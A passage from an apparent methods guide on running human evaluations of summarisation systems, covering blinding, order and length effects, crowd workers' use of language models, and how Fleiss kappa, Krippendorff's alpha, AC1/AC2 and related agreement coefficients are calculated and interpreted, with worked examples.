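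Fair pay depends on how long careful work takes. An average CNN/DailyMail article and four 53-word summaries come to 978 words, which take about four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Giving sixteen scores at eight seconds each adds another two minutes. At $15 an hour, six minutes' work should earn $1.50, which is what *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) paid for a similar task. Gillick and Liu got worse work when they paid 10 cents per summary instead of 7, apparently because the higher rate attracted people who wanted quick money. Both rates were so low that the result is weak evidence about decent pay.

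### Hiding who wrote what

*Blinding* means keeping annotators from knowing which system produced a summary. Even when the names are removed, other signs can reveal the system. One system may write in lower case, leave stray symbols or begin every summary with "Here is a summary of the article". Once annotators recognise a system, their opinion of it can influence every later score. Researchers should therefore give all summaries the same layout and remove such traces, unless the traces are part of what they want to evaluate. Karpinska and colleagues, for instance, restored normal text in the human stories, which the dataset stored as text split up for computer processing.

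Annotators should not see automatic scores or learn which result the researchers hope for. People who built one of the systems should not rate the summaries, because they want it to score well and may recognise its output even when it is unnamed. Annotators also should not see each other's scores, or their judgements will not be independent. In *MAPLE* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked a set of medical summaries and their evidence without knowing who had written the material or how the other had scored it. They gave identical scores 92.1% of the time, but the average scores were above 4.6 out of 5, which makes matches more likely.

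The question can influence annotators even when they don't know which system wrote each summary. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, hired annotators on Upwork to rank summaries by three language models. On CNN/DailyMail articles, annotators preferred StableLM to GPT-4 in 21% of cases when asked for an overall ranking, but in 76% when asked which summary best captured the main details. Both questions are legitimate, but if a group tells annotators to look for main details because its system is good at them, the result partly reflects that choice.

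### Length as a clue and a confounder

Annotators can identify a system by the length of its summaries as easily as by a stray symbol. If one system always writes 90 words and the others write 50, annotators will recognise it after a few articles. Length can also affect scores directly, because a longer summary has room for more facts and may look more thorough.

Suppose annotators give long summaries an average of 4.2 for relevance and short ones 3.6, whichever system wrote them. The new system writes 70 long and 30 short summaries, while its rival writes 30 long and 70 short. The new system will average 4.02 and its rival 3.78. That gap of 0.24 would disappear if the researchers compared the systems within each length group. The new system may still be better for readers who like detail, but the study would give no evidence that it is better at choosing facts.

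The simplest remedy is to give every system the same word limit, as the competition in Gillick and Liu's study did. Clark and colleagues cut each text at the end of the first sentence to reach 100 words. Karpinska and colleagues cut stories to at most 150 words, so the human and GPT-2 stories had nearly the same average length. Cutting works less well for summaries, because it can remove an important fact that the system put last. If lengths still differ, researchers can report scores for long and short summaries separately, or include length in the statistical analysis.

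### Sampling articles and balancing the order

Researchers should draw the articles at random, since a hand-picked set can unintentionally favour one system. Every system should summarise the same articles, because a system given easier ones could score higher without writing better summaries. In the expert scores that Gillick and Liu analysed, the topic explained 40% of the variation, three times as much as the system did.

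The order in which annotators read the summaries can also affect their scores. People may be generous at first and tired by the end, or may use the first summary to learn what the article says. Suppose four systems, W, X, Y and Z, are equally good and deserve 3.5 on every article. Annotators add 0.3 to the first summary they read and 0.1 to the second, then take 0.1 off the third and 0.3 off the fourth. If they always read the summaries in the order W, X, Y, Z, the systems will average 3.8, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.2. The study would show a gap of 0.6 between equal systems, and adding annotators who read in the same order would make that false result look more certain.

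A *Latin square* prevents this. It is a grid in which each system appears once in every row and once in every column:

| | Read first | Read second | Read third | Read fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | W | X | Z | Y |
| Article 2 | X | Y | W | Z |
| Article 3 | Y | Z | X | W |
| Article 4 | Z | W | Y | X |

System W now scores 3.8, 3.4, 3.2 and 3.6, an average of 3.5, and the other three systems get the same average. In this particular square, each system also comes directly after each of the others exactly once. With 100 articles, the researchers would use the square 25 times and start different annotators on different rows.

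The square is most useful in small studies, because simply shuffling the four summaries each time is almost as good in a large one. In this example, random imbalances would typically shift a system's average by about 0.11 points with only four ratings per system. With 100 articles and three annotators, and so 300 ratings per system, the shift would be about 0.01.

The previous item can also affect a score. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) studied ratings of Spanish-to-English translations. Workers had scored sets of 100 sentences on a 100-point scale, and at least 15 workers had seen each set in the same order. The researchers tested whether one sentence's score helped to predict the next, after allowing for the quality of the next translation.

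Workers, even good ones, scored translations 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the same sentence beforehand. The effect was strongest in the first third of each set and weakened as workers got used to the scale. In two other tasks with yes-or-no answers, workers instead tended to avoid repeating their last answer. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024) provides further evidence that judgements change with the order of items.

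Mathur and colleagues recommend showing the items to each worker in a separate random order. The previous item still influences each score, but in different directions for different workers, so averaging tends to cancel the influence. They did not expect the rankings of whole systems to change much, since the order of systems in their data was already random. The scores of individual translations were less trustworthy, which matters to anyone using them to test an automatic measure.

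### Annotators who use language models

All these precautions depend on a person doing the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to recognise summaries by ChatGPT. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found a rate of about a third among 168 Prolific workers.

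The researchers then divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways to stop workers using language models. With no precautions, estimated use was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image, so that its text could not be copied. Asking workers more vaguely to use their own words had no clear effect. Asking them afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers with clear evidence of use admitted it. The direct request also led people who did write their own summaries to keep fewer of the important keywords.

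Those figures describe 2023 and a writing task that suited chatbots. Later evidence is mixed. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated answers in studies from after 2022, among the seven survey studies it examined. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed language model use. However, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (October 2026) reported that such submissions are uncommon, though they are routinely approved. These findings are compatible, because a researcher who noticed only one case in years of work would still count among the 44. People who worry about the problem were also more likely to answer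 the survey.

Fully automated participants are a separate concern. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a March 2026 study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. This suggests that few Prolific participants are bots, but a person could watch the video and then ask a chatbot for the ratings.

Language model use is especially hard to detect in ratings because a 4 from a person looks the same as a 4 from a model. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed language model use, the most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, and only unusual speed can be seen when annotators give ratings. Copied ratings could also make a study look better. If three annotators paste the same article into the same model, they will probably get similar scores, which will raise Fleiss kappa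 even though none of them has read the article.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for annotators who copy a language model's ratings. The researchers first have a language model rate the items. They then group the items by the model's score and look for agreement among annotators within each group. Among the summaries the model rated 4, for example, two careful readers may both give one a 5 and another a 3, which shows that they noticed something the model missed. An annotator who copied the model will have given every summary in that group a 4, so their scores will match a colleague's no more often on the same summary than on two different ones.

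An annotator's score in this test is the rate of agreement on the same item minus the rate on different items, so a copier scores about zero. In simulations with two datasets of subjective labels, this method detected cheats in mixed crowds more robustly than the others tested. It works less well if the annotators used a very different model from the researchers, or if they read the summaries and blended their own view with the model's. It also can't distinguish a copier from an honest person whose ratings carry no extra information, so a low score justifies a closer look but doesn't prove cheating.

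Prevention is probably more effective than detection, but showing the article as a picture is a weaker obstacle than it was in 2023 because current models read images easily. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend clear rules, short and engaging tasks, and supervised or in-house annotators when human judgement is essential. For a study of 100 articles, a few freelancers whom the researchers can talk to may be safer than a hundred anonymous workers.

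### What a paper has to report

Readers can judge these choices only if they know about them. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, jokes and similar text. Of these, 14 did not say how many people had rated each item, 32 omitted the workers' qualifications and 35 omitted their pay. Clark and colleagues, who cite the same complaint from van der Lee and colleagues (2019), ask researchers to publish their instructions and any training as well. For a summarisation study, a useful account would include:

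- where the annotators came from, how many there were, what they were paid and how many items each one rated;
- the exact questions, instructions and practice items, with a picture of the screen;
- how the researchers chose the articles, and the average length of each system's summaries;
- what the annotators knew about the systems, and how the researchers set the order of articles and summaries;
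- the rules for excluding people, when the researchers set them, and the results with and without the excluded ratings;
- every individual rating, with an anonymous code for the annotator and the position of the summary.

The individual ratings matter because even a detailed description can be wrong. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports that researchers trying to repeat published human evaluations found flaws in every experiment they had selected, including outputs loaded from the wrong system, participants excluded without a fixed rule, and published figures that did not match the data. A reader who has the ratings and the summaries can recalculate the averages and check that each summary belongs to the system named beside it.

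## How Fleiss kappa is calculated and read

Readers who have the individual ratings can also recalculate how well the annotators agreed. Researchers often report agreement as Fleiss kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. A kappa of 1 means the annotators agreed on the score for every item, and 0 means their scores matched only as often as expected by chance.

### The formula

In the formulas below, n is the number of annotators who score each item, nᵢⱼ is the number of them who gave item i the score j, and Σ means adding up over every point on the scale. The calculation has four steps:

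1. For each item, find the share of annotator pairs who gave it the same score: Pᵢ = Σ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).
2. Average Pᵢ over all items to get the observed agreement, P. This is the raw percentage agreement.
3. Find the share pⱼ of all the study's ratings that fall on each point, square these shares and add them up: Pₑ = Σ pⱼ². This is the chance agreement, the probability that two ratings drawn at random from the whole study match.
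4. Calculate kappa = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

The last step divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. If annotators match 70% of the time and chance would give 40%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Kappa is negative if they match less often than chance predicts, with a minimum of −Pₑ / (1 − Pₑ). According to *Measurement in Health and Disease*, only values from 0 to 1 have a useful meaning.

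Fleiss kappa compares the raters' agreement with the agreement expected if they drew scores at random from the study's own distribution. This discounts agreement that comes from shared habits, such as giving most summaries a 4, although raters don't actually score at random.

Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that Fleiss kappa, despite its name, extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, the best-known statistic for two annotators. Scott's pi is older, and the two differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own distribution of scores, while Scott's pi pools both annotators' ratings.

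The difference between Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi matters when one annotator is stricter than another. Suppose annotator A calls 90 of 100 summaries faithful, and annotator B calls only 50 of those 90 faithful and rejects the rest of the 100. They agree on 60 summaries. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50, which gives a kappa of 0.20. Scott's method pools the labels, 70% of which are "faithful", so chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and pi is 0.05. Artstein and Poesio prefer the pooled version for measuring reliability, because a repeat of the study would use other annotators, whose differences in strictness would also affect the results. In practice the two values are usually close, and they get closer as researchers add annotators.

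Fleiss kappa needs the same number of ratings for every item, but the ratings can come from different people. This suits crowdsourcing, where 40 workers might each rate a few summaries. But the calculation uses only how many times each item received each score, so readers cannot tell from a low kappa whether one strict annotator caused it.

### Ten summaries worked through

In this invented study, three annotators score ten summaries for coherence from 1 to 5. Each summary gets three scores, and so has three pairs of scores to compare:

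| Summary | Scores | Pairs that match | Pairs one point apart | Pairs two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5, 4, 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4, 5, 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 4, 4, 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 5, 4, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 11 | 16 | 3 |

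Dividing the matches in each row by three gives Pᵢ, which is 1/3 for five summaries, 1 for two and 0 for three. The average is P = 11/30 ≈ 0.367.

The 30 ratings consist of eleven 5s, fourteen 4s, four 3s and one 2. Chance agreement is therefore (11/30)² + (14/30)² + (4/30)² + (1/30)² = 0.371, slightly more than the observed agreement. Kappa is (0.367 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371) = −0.01.

This result seems harsh, because 27 of the 30 pairs lie within one point of each other. The formula treats the categories as unordered, like medical diagnoses, so it counts a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Kappa therefore misses much of the agreement on a five-point scale, where most disagreements are between neighbouring points.

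Krippendorff's alpha lets researchers choose how to measure disagreement, so it can account for the distance between scores. Its formula is alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the study. If every mismatch counts as 1, then Dₒ = 19/30 = 0.633. The 30 ratings form 435 pairs, of which 283 differ, so Dₑ = 0.651 and alpha is 0.03. Alpha is slightly higher than kappa because Dₑ excludes pairs of a rating with itself, which has little effect in a large study.

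If disagreement is instead measured as the squared distance between scores, a one-point gap counts as 1 and a two-point gap as 4. Dₒ is then (16 × 1 + 3 × 4) / 30 = 0.93. The same calculation for all 435 pairs gives Dₑ = 1.25, and alpha rises to 0.26.

Ignoring near misses therefore explains part of the low kappa, but 0.26 is still low. The 27 close pairs are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because most ratings in the study are 4s and 5s. Two ratings drawn at random from different summaries would be within one point of each other about 84% of the time, compared with 90% for ratings of the same summary.

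### When most items get the same label

Kappa can also be low when annotators almost always match exactly. Suppose two annotators label 100 summaries as faithful or unfaithful and agree on 90 of them. In each row below, both annotators use the label "faithful" equally often:

| Summaries each annotator calls faithful | Both say faithful | Both say unfaithful | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 0.80 |
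| 70 | 65 | 25 | 0.76 |
| 80 | 75 | 15 | 0.69 |
| 90 | 85 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 95 | 90 | 0 | −0.05 |

Raw agreement is 90% throughout, but chance agreement rises from 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in the top row to 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 in the bottom row, where two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed slightly more often than these annotators did. This is the *prevalence effect*, which many researchers call the kappa paradox. Artstein and Poesio trace the discussion to papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), who considered it a flaw that high agreement could produce a low kappa. A moderate imbalance lowers kappa only slightly, to 0.76 in the row with 70 faithful summaries. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* gives the same value for 90% agreement when shared positive labels outnumber shared negative ones by 2.6 to 1.

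Artstein and Poesio argue that the low value is justified, because reliable annotators should be able to tell the categories apart. In the bottom row, the two annotators each marked five summaries as unfaithful, but never the same one. A third person who labelled every summary faithful without reading it would agree with each of them 95% of the time. The labels are useless for finding the summaries with errors, so kappa should be near zero.

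A high kappa is harder to reach when one label is rare, but still possible. Kappa is then roughly the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. If each annotator had marked five summaries as unfaithful, four of them the same, they would have agreed on 98 of the 100 and kappa would be 0.79.

This also explains some kappas of zero that look like calculation errors. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Cohen's kappa was 0.000 for sets of labels in which one annotator chose the most common label every time. Kappa is always zero in that case, whatever the other annotator does, because observed and chance agreement are identical. The researchers call kappa "heavily deflated" and rely on other statistics, but an annotator who gives every item the same label provides no evidence of being able to tell the items apart. A similar pattern may explain the kappa of 0.00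 reported alongside 90% raw agreement in *Social Story Frames*.

Most of the labels can still be right when kappa is near zero. Both annotators in the bottom row rated 95% of the summaries faithful, and that may be a good estimate of the overall rate even though they disagree about which summaries are unfaithful. A researcher who only wants that rate needs to know whether the annotators would have noticed more errors if the summaries had contained them. Planting errors in some summaries would test this and make the labels less one-sided.

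### Where the thresholds come from

To interpret a kappa, most researchers use one of two sets of thresholds. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, gave each range a name:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Common rule from content analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Discard |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Discard |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Discard |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Discard |
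| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Discard below 0.67, tentative conclusions above |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Good reliability |

Landis and Koch offered their labels for ranges of kappa as benchmarks, so that they could discuss a single example in consistent terms. In that example, two neurologists had sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 33 of 69 in New Orleans, which gives kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called the divisions between their labels "clearly arbitrary", and they had no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 was good enough for any particular purpose.

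The stricter rule comes from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis, a method in which researchers sort texts into categories and draw conclusions from the counts. Jean Carletta introduced the rule to computational linguistics in 1996. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 limit very cautiously and later treated 0.80 as the minimum for any serious purpose. In a 2002 textbook, Neuendorf was stricter still, concluding that everyone would accept 0.90 and that 0.80 would be acceptable in most situations.

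A kappa of 0.35 is therefore "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale but grounds for discarding the data under Krippendorff's cut-offs. The scale describes the strength of agreement, whereas the cut-offs are for deciding whether to use the labels. Strict cut-offs make sense in content analysis, where several people often label a small test set and then each remaining text is labelled by one person, whose errors go straight into the results. A summarisation study that only compares systems' average scores can tolerate more disagreement.

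The names for kappa ranges can also make a result sound better than it is. In *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether stories by three systems were biased. They report a kappa of 0.297 as "moderate" agreement, though it is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale. They also note that earlier research on offensive language had a similar kappa, which is a more useful comparison. Neither label helps much in judging their main result, which is a difference of one story. By majority vote of five annotators, two of 20 stories by their system were biased, compared with three of 20 for each of the others.

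### Scale length, pooling and sample size

Adding categories can raise or lower kappa, depending on the mistakes annotators make. Suppose two annotators each choose the correct label 85% of the time, all labels are equally common, and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels. Kappa is 0.49 with two labels and 0.66 with five, because annotators agree by chance less often with five. On a Likert scale, though, most mistakes fall on a neighbouring point, so extra points give annotators more ways to disagree slightly, which tends to lower kappa.

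Researchers sometimes merge points on the scale to raise agreement. In the ten-summary example, separating 4 and 5 from the lower points raises raw agreement from 0.37 to 0.73, but kappa only rises to 0.04. Separating 5 from the lower points gives lower raw agreement (0.60) but a higher kappa (0.14). Researchers who try several groupings and report the best one will overstate their agreement, so they should choose the grouping before looking at the ratings.

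Combining criteria can raise kappa much more. Suppose annotators toss a coin to score every summary 4 or 5 for fluency, and again to score it 1 or 2 for depth. Kappa is zero for each criterion. If the researchers pool the ratings, observed agreement is still 0.5, but the four scores are now equally common, so chance agreement falls to 0.25 and kappa rises to 0.33. The annotators appear to agree because fluency always scores higher than depth.

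In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts judge 30 answers from a chemistry assistant on four criteria. Fleiss kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three. Pooling all the judgements gave 0.54, higher than the average of the four values. Granqvist and colleagues explain that differences between criteria contribute to the pooled figure and advise interpreting each criterion separately.

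Including very bad summaries can also raise kappa. If the researchers added five summaries of gibberish to the earlier ten, and all three annotators gave each a 1, kappa would rise from −0.01 to 0.42, even though the annotators would be no better at telling the original ten apart. A study that includes a weak baseline can therefore report higher agreement than one that compares only good systems, even with the same annotators and instructions.

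Kappa is also an estimate from a sample of items, and it can be rough. For the ten summaries, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.29. With 100 summaries and similar ratings, the margin would shrink to about 0.09 either way. Researchers can also get an interval by *bootstrapping* the items. They draw a new set of items at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, recalculate kappa, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) uses this method for Fleiss kappa. When four systems summarise each article, it is better to draw whole articles, since summaries of the same article are not independent.

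Some papers report instead that their kappa is significantly greater than zero, which is much weaker evidence. With 400 summaries and ratings like those above, the standard error would be about 0.024. A kappa of 0.06 would be statistically significant, even though annotators achieved only 6% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Jacob Cohen, who introduced his kappa in 1960, called such a result trivial. It is more useful to check whether the whole confidence interval lies above the level of agreement that the study needs.

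### Other coefficients for ordered scores

*Weighted kappa* extends Cohen's kappa to ordered scores by counting near misses as partial agreement. Cicchetti and Fleiss recommend it for ordinal ratings in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, and found that it needs between 20 and 100 items, depending on the number of points on the scale. It compares two annotators at a time, so studies with three usually report the average over pairs. For the ten summaries, with squared distances, the three pairs have weighted kappas of 0.60, 0.35 and −0.16, which average 0.26, the same as alpha. The wide range illustrates why ten items are too few.

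Alpha also depends on the choice of weights. For the same ratings, it falls from 0.26 to 0.12 if a two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap instead of four times as much. Weighting also requires a scale ordered from bad to good. One of Granqvist and colleagues' criteria had the labels "below target", "on target" and "above target", and they note that weighting isn't strictly appropriate there because the two ends are opposite failures.

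Squared distances treat the steps between points as equal, which Likert scales don't guarantee. *Ordinal alpha* avoids this by measuring distance in ranks. The distance between two points is the number of ratings that fall between them plus half the ratings on the two points themselves. For the ten summaries, 4 and 5 are 12.5 apart because many ratings fall on them, while 2 and 3 are 2.5 apart. Squaring these distances gives an alpha of 0.23. Ordinal alpha is a sensible default for Likert ratings, and it can also be calculated when some ratings are missing.

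The *intraclass correlation* treats scores as equally spaced and estimates the share of their variation that comes from differences between items. It is 0.27 for the ten summaries. Banerjee et al. (1999) note in *Beyond kappa* that one version of it for two annotators and unordered labels is algebraically the same as Scott's pi. This equivalence helps explain the prevalence effect. If the items hardly differ, even small disagreements make up most of the variation, and the coefficient is low.

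Intraclass correlations come in several versions, and a paper needs to name the one it uses. The 0.27 is for a single annotator's scores, and the value for the average of three annotators is 0.52. Versions also differ in whether they count differences in annotators' strictness as disagreement. In the coherence study from the first section, where raw agreement was zero, Fleiss kappa is −0.27, while the intraclass correlation is 0.20 if those differences count and 0.67 if they don't. The 0.67 is more relevant there because every annotator scored both systems.

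All these coefficients are still low when items are nearly alike. Two others were designed to avoid that. *Prevalence-adjusted kappa* assumes that random annotators would use all points equally often, so chance agreement is 1/q on a scale with q points, regardless of how people used it. With two labels, the coefficient is 2P − 1, which gives 0.80 in every row of the faithfulness table. Artstein and Poesio discuss the same calculation under the name S and object that adding categories nobody uses raises its value. For the ten summaries, it is 0.21 on the five-point scale, but it would be 0.30 if the researchers had offered ten points and the annotators had given the same scores.

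*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa. Its chance agreement is Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (q − 1), where pⱼ is the share of ratings in category j and q is the number of categories. When almost all ratings are the same, this value falls towards 0, while the chance agreement in Fleiss kappa rises towards 1. AC2 is the version for ordered scores. *PrivDev* (2026) gives the usual weight for two scores as 1 − (d / L)², where d is the distance between them and L is the distance between the ends of the scale. On a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 count as 94% agreement.

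Many recent studies prefer these coefficients when ratings are one-sided. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two people applied ten yes-or-no codes to 1,482 social media posts. Average raw agreement was 94.9% and AC1 was 0.93, while Cohen's kappa and alpha were about 0.51. The researchers consider AC1 the better guide. But for rare codes, a kappa near 0.5 means roughly that when one person applied a code, the other did so only about half the time. This would matter a great deal to anyone studying the posts with a particular code. The researchers also reported agreement on the positive labels separately, which is clearer than either coefficient.

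The arguments for AC2 are similar. *ChemExplain* (2026) uses it because the study's 1-to-5 ratings clustered near the top. AC2 is stable in such cases because it assumes much less chance agreement when ratings are one-sided. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead attributes the stability to a denominator that is zero only when all ratings fall into one category, but the same is true of Fleiss kappa. AC2's assumption about chance agreement may be reasonable if the summaries are all excellent, but not if the annotators are giving 5s out of habit.

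A simple test is to apply each coefficient to annotators who don't read the texts at all. Suppose each of them gives a 5 three times in four and a 4 otherwise, at random. The table shows what each coefficient would be in a large study, beside its value for the ten summaries:

| Coefficient | Ten summaries | Annotators who ignore the text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Fleiss kappa | −0.01 | 0 |
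| Alpha, unordered | 0.03 | 0 |
| Alpha, ordinal | 0.23 | 0 |
| Alpha, squared distances | 0.26 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa, squared distances | 0.26 | 0 |
| Intraclass correlation, one annotator | 0.27 | 0 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa, squared distances | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| AC1 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| AC2, squared distances | 0.86 | 0.96 |

AC2 is higher for annotators who ignore the text than for those who read it, because random 4s and 5s are closer together than honest scores from 2 to 5. AC1 has the same problem in the faithfulness table, where it rises from 0.80 to 0.89 as the number of summaries that both annotators call unfaithful falls from 45 to zero. These coefficients measure how close the scores are, which can be worth knowing, but they can't show that annotators distinguished one text from another.

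### A defence of very low kappas

Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, relied on an adjusted coefficient to defend some extremely low kappas. They compared role-played cyberbullying conversations between teenagers with conversations written by three language models. Three experts read 99 snippets of up to 20 messages without knowing where each came from. They said whether it contained cyberbullying and rated three other qualities from 1 to 5. The adjusted index is a prevalence-adjusted kappa for ordinal scales:

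| Question | Fleiss kappa | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|
| Contains cyberbullying (yes or no) | 0.509 | 0.704 |
| Relevant to the scenario | 0.012 | 0.917 |
| Plausible behaviour for each role | 0.073 | 0.787 |
| Socially realistic | −0.030 | 0.861 |

Kazemi and colleagues argue that kappa was artificially low because the experts gave nearly everything a 4 or 5, and that the adjusted index shows robust agreement. They are right that the scores were close together. Kappa also treated a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, which is a fair reason not to rely on it alone.

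However, the adjusted index would have been about as high if the experts had not read the snippets. The imaginary annotators in the previous table would give an average rating of 4.75, with a kappa of about 0 and an adjusted index of 0.91 if near misses get partial credit based on squared distance. The real experts' ratings for scenario relevance averaged about 4.75, with a kappa of 0.01 and an adjusted index of 0.92. The index must give some credit for near misses, because the reported averages would be impossible if only exact matches counted.

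The experts surely read the snippets, since their kappa of 0.51 on the yes-or-no question is far above chance. The adjusted index of 0.92 isn't evidence of that, but it supports the claim that most snippets seemed relevant to their scenario, provided the experts gave low scores when they were deserved. It doesn't show which snippets were more realistic than others. On social realism, conversations by Llama averaged 4.36 and those by Grok averaged 4.04, and the experts' exact scores for individual snippets matched no better than chance. The difference could still be real, because each average combines many ratings, but the adjusted index is not evidence either way.

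If all three experts gave every snippet a 5, the adjusted index, AC1 and AC2 would all be 1, but Fleiss kappa would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Papers sometimes print a zero in such cases. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two people agreed on all 14 models they scored for one attribute, and the reported kappa is 0.00. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 if the scores vary, so that zero must stand for an undefined value. It is better to report that every item got the same score and that the data cannot show whether the annotators could have told good items from bad.

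Ordinal alpha or an intraclass correlation would have been a fairer test of the cyberbullying ratings than either figure in the table. Both count near misses as partial agreement, but would be about zero for annotators who ignored the text. A value well above zero would have supported Kazemi and colleagues' argument that kappa had hidden real agreement. The counts of each score would also help, by showing how much the ratings varied. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), for example, weighted kappa was erratic on Likert scores that were nearly all the same, but was 0.85 to 0.91 on a measure whose values were well spread out.

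## How much agreement summarisation studies report

Most researchers who evaluate generated text give no agreement figure. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) examined 135 papers with human evaluations, published in specialist text-generation venues between 2008 and 2018. Only 24 (18%) reported how much the annotators agreed. Two-thirds of those 24 appeared in 2016 or later, so the practice was spreading. Hardly any of the 24 gave the number of items used to calculate agreement.

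These were the most common measures in the 24 papers, some of which used two:

| Measure | Papers | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage agreement | 7 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 5 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Fleiss kappa | 5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Kappa of an unnamed kind | 3 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

An average Fleiss kappa of 0.53 is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale but below Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.67 for usable data. The average comes from only five papers and covers many kinds of generated text, not just summaries. It may also overstate typical agreement, since researchers who get a low kappa have a reason not to report it.

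The rows of the table cannot be compared with each other. They come from different papers, and the agreement measures can give very different values even on identical ratings, as they did for the ten summaries in the previous section. Annotators in a paper that reports an alpha of 0.6 were therefore not necessarily more consistent than those in a paper that reports a Fleiss kappa of 0.4.

According to Amidei and colleagues, nine of the 24 papers (37%) also used a measure that did not suit their data, such as Fleiss kappa for interval data. Fleiss kappa counts near misses as full disagreement, so some of the low values in the literature probably reflect the choice of statistic more than the annotators.

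### Three alphas from one dataset

The best-known figures for news summaries come from *SummEval*, in which five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary on four criteria. The crowd workers lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia and had at least 10,000 approved tasks each. The experts had written research papers or a thesis on summarisation. Using alpha with squared distances, Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement of 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts, and considered both too low.

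The three experts then did a second round, which raised alpha to 0.71. If one expert's score differed from another's by more than two points, and the other two were within a point of each other, the expert with the outlying score had to recheck the summary. If scores differed by more than two points without that pattern, all three rechecked it. They could see each other's first-round scores when rechecking.

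A few revisions of this kind can raise alpha a great deal, because squaring makes one four-point gap count as much as sixteen one-point gaps. Suppose three experts score ten summaries as follows:

| Summary | First round | After review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 2 | 5, 5, **4** |
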